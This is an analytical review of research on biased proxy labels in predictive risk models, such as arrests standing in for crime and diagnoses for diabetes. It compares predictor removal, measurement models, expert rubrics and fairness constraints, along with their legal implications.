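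It is also unclear which of the 22 removed predictors made the fuller model worse. The researchers removed past costs, age, sex and race together, and some of these may have been helpful. Older people are more likely to develop chronic diseases, so a model that kept age and dropped past costs might do better than either of the two they tested. Theorem 1 covers the removal of several predictors at once, but it doesn't identify which ones to put back. The felony study is clearer because its two models differ by only one predictor.

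The measure of need is also imperfect, because medical records can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Neither is directly relevant to stroke, but both identify people who use a lot of health care. If the records miss more illness among Black patients, the count of high-needs patients understates how many of the Black patients enrolled by the simple model have high needs.

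But the same flaw could also favour the simple model. Chronic diseases last, so a patient with three on record this year will usually have three on record next year, which gives an advantage to a model that relies entirely on current diagnoses. Both models will miss people with undiagnosed illnesses. The number of diseases is also an imperfect guide to who would benefit from extra care, since a patient with three well-controlled conditions may need less help than one with a single condition that is getting worse.

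## Policy implications and responses from other researchers

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise anyone who builds a risk score to first try to collect the true label. Obermeyer's team showed that this can work in health care, where measures of illness can replace spending as the label. An analyst who can do the same mostly no longer has to decide which predictors to leave out.

If collecting the true label for everyone would cost too much, they suggest collecting it for a smaller group. The group may be too small to train a model on, but researchers can still use it to check which predictors help. For example, a health system could pay for full medical examinations of 1,000 patients. It would train a simple and a complex model on the spending of all its patients, and then check which model better predicts the illnesses found in the examinations. The health system should choose the 1,000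 patients at random. If it examined only people who already see a doctor often, it would miss many of the illnesses that don't show up in spending data.

If nobody can observe the true label, Nyarko and his coauthors recommend simulating it, as they did in the felony study. The analyst uses knowledge of the field to choose a range of plausible assumptions, then checks whether the same model performs better across that range. If the simple model always does better, the analyst can choose it, but otherwise the analyst still has to decide which assumptions to believe.

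They also urge caution about predictors that "do not appear to be directly risk relevant". They think such predictors often do little to improve accuracy on the true outcome, and may reduce it or widen disparities. This advice is looser than their theorem, and they don't define the phrase. Age at first offence, for instance, doesn't cause violence, but it predicted violence well in Philadelphia. The theorem gives no reason to drop it unless it predicts arrest much more strongly than it predicts crime. It's probably best to read the advice as a prompt to ask how a predictor could affect the record without affecting the outcome.

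Nyarko gave similar advice to Stanford HAI in May 2024. He said that researchers should be careful when they have only a proxy for the data they care about, and that excluding some data can make predictions more accurate and more equitable. In Stanford Law School's *AI Bias and Risk Models*, he said the kitchen-sink argument assumes that historical data on the outcome exist, which "is rarely the case". He added that training on less data, meaning fewer predictors rather than fewer people, can be better.

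The Stanford HAI article overstates one result. Its writer reports that Nyarko and his co-authors "showed that arrests can actually be a poor predictor of risk to public safety". The felony study couldn't have shown this, because the researchers simulated who committed crimes. They assumed various relationships between neighbourhood and crime, and took their evidence of uneven enforcement from earlier studies of drug arrests and speeding.

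### Tools already in use

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that many common criminal risk tools already leave out location. New Jersey's pretrial tool seems to be one of them. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, quote a summary that lists its factors as age at the current arrest, criminal history, past failures to appear in court and past sentences of incarceration. For a tool like this, the paper by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues mainly provides a reason not to add location.

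Some other tools also use past employment and gang affiliation. If police watch suspected gang members more closely, being on a gang list could raise a person's chance of arrest for the same behaviour. But gang members may also commit more crime, so it isn't obvious that a model should leave out gang affiliation.

These choices could affect many people. Over 60% of the US population lives in places that use pretrial risk tools, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper that Zanger-Tishler co-wrote. They argue that people should judge such tools by their effects on decisions and outcomes, not only by accuracy. For example, Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out seems to have had little or no effect on student success, and a better choice of predictors would not by itself fix that.

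### Modelling the error in the label

Mikhaeil and colleagues propose keeping the predictor and modelling the error in the label. They tested this on the simulated example of neighbourhood, behaviour and arrest. Their measurement model treats behaviour as an unobserved variable and infers it from arrests, using equations for how neighbourhood affects behaviour and how both affect arrests.

Arrest data alone can't determine those equations. The data show the total effect of policing on arrests, α + γβ, but not how much of it comes from differences in crime (γβ) and how much from more arrests for the same crime (α). The analyst therefore has to supply β and γ from other knowledge, which in a Bayesian model like this one means choosing a prior that states how plausible each value is before the data are considered. Mikhaeil and colleagues centred their priors on the true values, which they knew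 because they had generated the data, and gave each prior a standard deviation of 0.1.

With these priors, the measurement model predicted behaviour better than both regressions at every value of β, and about as well as a model trained on behaviour itself. Its errors were also uncorrelated with neighbourhood.

In practice, an analyst wouldn't know the true values of β and γ, so the researchers also tried wrong ones. A wrong value for either made the predictions less accurate, and a wrong β also made the errors depend on neighbourhood again.

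The formulas behind the simulation explain this. If the analyst has unlimited data and fixes β and γ at assumed values, the prediction is:

Predicted behaviour = assumed β × policing + weight × (past arrests − average past arrests in similarly policed areas)

A wrong β raises or lowers the scores of everyone in an area together. A wrong γ affects only the weight, which determines how much a person's score changes when they have more arrests than their neighbours. This makes individual scores less accurate but doesn't favour one area over another on average.

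The formulas also show how precise a measurement model's assumptions have to be. When β is 0.2 and the other parameters are 0.4, a measurement model with the right values has an RMSE of 0.963 on behaviour, compared with 0.967 for the simple regression. This small advantage disappears if the assumed β is wrong by more than about 0.1, and an analyst who assumed that β was zero would get an RMSE of 0.983. Leaving out neighbourhood is a cruder solution, but it requires less knowledge, because an analyst only needs to know whether β is below about 0.38 to choose correctly between the two regressions.

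Mikhaeil and colleagues accept that correct priors may be unrealistic for crime, because nobody can observe the true crime rate. They reply that the regressions also depend on assumptions about crime and policing, but those assumptions are implicit. A measurement model at least makes it easy to vary the assumptions and see how the predictions change. This is a good reason to use such a model for sensitivity analysis, even when nobody knows β well enough to trust its scores.

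### Undiagnosed diabetes

The case for a measurement model is stronger in medicine, where researchers can sometimes measure the error. Mikhaeil and colleagues used a national health survey that asks people whether they have been diagnosed with diabetes and measures their blood sugar. Diagnosis is the proxy for the true label, diabetes. An estimated 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance.

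Suppose 10% of people of a certain age and weight have diabetes, whether or not they have insurance, but doctors have diagnosed it in only 8.4% of the insured and 7.1% of the uninsured. A model that predicts diagnosis and uses insurance status will give uninsured people a lower risk score, although their real risk is the same. Without insurance status, it will give both groups the same score, which is still too low. But an analyst who knows that doctors diagnose 84% of cases among the insured and 71% among the uninsured can divide 8.4% by 0.84 and 7.1% by 0.71, and get 10% for both groups.

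The researchers' measurement model is a more detailed version of this correction. It gives each person an unobserved severity of disease, and assumes that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them and that no one has a false diagnosis. Leaving out insurance status improved predictions of actual diabetes, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues would expect. The measurement model improved them further, and its predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the true label.

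Goel and Zanger-Tishler had suggested the diabetes example to the researchers, so it isn't a fully independent test of their idea. The example also depends on blood sugar measurements from a sample of people, without which nobody would know the rates of missed diagnosis. Crime has no equivalent test. Surveys ask people about their own offending, but respondents may not tell the truth.

### The legal problem with corrections

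Corrections of this kind are legally harder when they depend on race or another protected trait. Suppose police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offence. A measurement model might then give a Black defendant a lower score than a white defendant with the same record, because the same number of arrests would suggest fewer crimes. That could make the scores more accurate, but it would also treat two people differently because of their race. American lawyers call this disparate treatment, and the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution restricts it.

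Mikhaeil and colleagues say they can't offer their method as general advice because this tension has no general solution. Leaving race out avoids the explicit use of a protected trait, but it doesn't correct the errors in arrest records. A court that can't use the correction may have to accept a less accurate score.

### Choosing predictors with expert rubrics

Islev and colleagues raise a different objection. They consider the theorem an important insight, but say that Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel "do not offer a constructive method for selecting the features to remove". Goel co-wrote both papers, so he is partly criticizing his own work. They propose asking experts what should matter for a decision, turning the answers into a list of measures called a rubric, and giving the model only those measures.

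They tested this in the same admissions study that checked the theorem against data. Of the rubric's 396 measures, 335 concern academic records, and the rest cover recommendation letters, essays and work history. The researchers developed the measures with the admissions officers, and a language model used them to score all 1,112 applications.

The officers had rated each application from 4 to 20. The researchers biased these ratings by raising men's and lowering women's by an average of 0 to 2.5 points each, so the largest average penalty for women relative to men was 5 points.

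For comparison, the researchers trained models on text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that encode a document's content. The models weren't given applicants' gender, but the embeddings predicted it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other signs of gender before encoding the text, the embeddings still predicted gender with an AUC of 81%.

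At the highest level of bias, the text model ranked almost no women in the top 20% of applicants. At every level of bias, the rubric model chose the groups that were most balanced and had the highest original ratings. It was the most accurate model on the original ratings, although the least accurate on the biased ones.

This is good evidence that the idea can work, but the test was favourable to it. The added bias depended only on gender, which the rubric leaves out. The admissions office that produced the original ratings also helped write the rubric, so it isn't surprising that the rubric captured most of what determined those ratings.

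A rubric also can't prevent a biased label from giving legitimate measures the wrong weight. Islev and colleagues give the example of public service, which a model may weight too little if women do more of it and the label is biased against women. The same problem would arise in criminal justice, where almost any expert would include past arrests in the rubric.

Their results also show a danger in leaving out too much information. Before the researchers added any bias, the text model scored the male version of an application 0.67 points lower, on average, than the female version. They think this happened because the embeddings lacked relevant information, such as details of academic performance, and the model used gender as a substitute. The difference almost disappeared when they also gave the model the rubric measures.

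### Experiments with other data sets

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested the effects of label bias more widely, using seven data sets on subjects such as income, credit, recidivism and chest X-rays. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the training data, but not in the test data. They then compared how often the models correctly identified people with favourable outcomes in each group.

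In the income data, the models originally identified high-earning men 8 percentage points more often than high-earning women. Changing the labels of 20% of the high-earning women increased the gap to 21 points, and changing all of them increased it to 55. Removing every woman from the training data produced a gap of only 21 points, so wrong labels for all the high-earning women did far more damage than having no data on women.

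Label bias generally did more harm when the other predictors revealed a person's group. In the income data, they predicted gender with an AUC of 93%. In data on defendants whom courts had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, they predicted race with an AUC of only 69%, and changing the labels had no statistically significant effect. When the researchers removed the predictors most correlated with gender from the income data, one at a time, the changed labels did less harm.

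This supports the view that extra predictors help a model learn the error in its label. But Ceccon and colleagues measured gaps between groups, and a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate predictions. Hours of work, for example, might correlate with gender and also help predict income. A correlation with a protected trait is a reason to examine a predictor more closely, but applying the theorem requires comparing how the predictor relates to the proxy with how it relates to the true label.

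### When accuracy and fairness conflict

Nyarko and Goel have also argued for *including* a sensitive predictor. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), they and their co-authors criticize three common rules for making algorithms fair: leaving out protected traits, giving each group the same rate of positive decisions, and equalizing error rates across groups. They argue that these rules can harm every group, including the ones the rules are meant to protect.

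Their main example is diabetes screening, which they consider worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. They describe a model without race that estimates a 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at 1.15%. The real risk for such patients is close to 2%, so the model wrongly advises against screening. They estimate that leaving out race would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who would benefit from it and lead to unnecessary screening for about 9% of white patients.

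Screening every group at the same rate causes similar problems. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to screen white patients with a risk above about 1%, but Asian patients only if their risk was above about 2.5%. Some white patients would be tested unnecessarily, and some Asian patients who needed a test wouldn't get one.

This is consistent with the kitchen-sink paper. The diabetes data come from the same national survey that Mikhaeil's team used, and its laboratory tests can detect undiagnosed diabetes. Whether a predictor is sensitive doesn't determine whether adding it will help or do harm. Adding race can help when the label is accurate, and adding insurance status can do harm when the label is diagnosis.

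In a law article, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object to the view that fairer criminal risk scores must be less accurate and so endanger the public. They trained a model on COMPAS data and forced it to rate about the same share of each racial group as high risk. Its accuracy fell by 31% for Black people and 5% for everyone else. But they argue that this isn't a real loss to society, because accuracy at predicting rearrest isn't the same as accuracy at predicting crime.

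The article cites Zanger-Tishler and colleagues for the neighbourhood example and the point that arrest is only a proxy for crime. One footnote quotes their conclusion that a person from a heavily policed area is less likely to offend, but leaves out the assumption that neighbourhood has little effect on crime. Elsewhere, the article lists *Designing Equitable Algorithms* among works that treat fairness as having drawbacks for society, so it cites work by Nyarko and Goel on both sides of its argument.

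The listing is partly fair, since Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think fairness rules can make outcomes worse. But they emphasize the harm to marginalized groups themselves, and their main example is about missed medical tests, not the release of dangerous people.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that a model can become worse at predicting arrest without becoming worse at predicting crime, as Theorem 1 proves. But they also argue that a fairness constraint would correct the error in the label, which doesn't follow. Suppose that arrest records imply a risk of 36% in one group and 20% in another, and that a constraint gives both groups an average score of 28%. If the true rates of offending are 29% and 27%, the constraint reduces the error in each group's average from 7 points to 1. If the true rates are 34% and 22%, it increases the error from 2 points to 6. Their data can't show which case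 is closer to the truth, because no one has recorded who committed crimes.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how well the label measures the outcome. When a blood test can measure the outcome, the case for using accurate risk estimates and against forcing equal decision rates is strong. That case is weaker when the estimates are based on arrests, but equal rates would not necessarily be more accurate.

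No court, agency or legislature appears to have relied on the kitchen-sink paper so far, and its legal influence seems limited to academic writing. Developers of risk tools could follow its advice without citing it, but leaving out location isn't evidence that they did, because many tools already left it out before the paper appeared.
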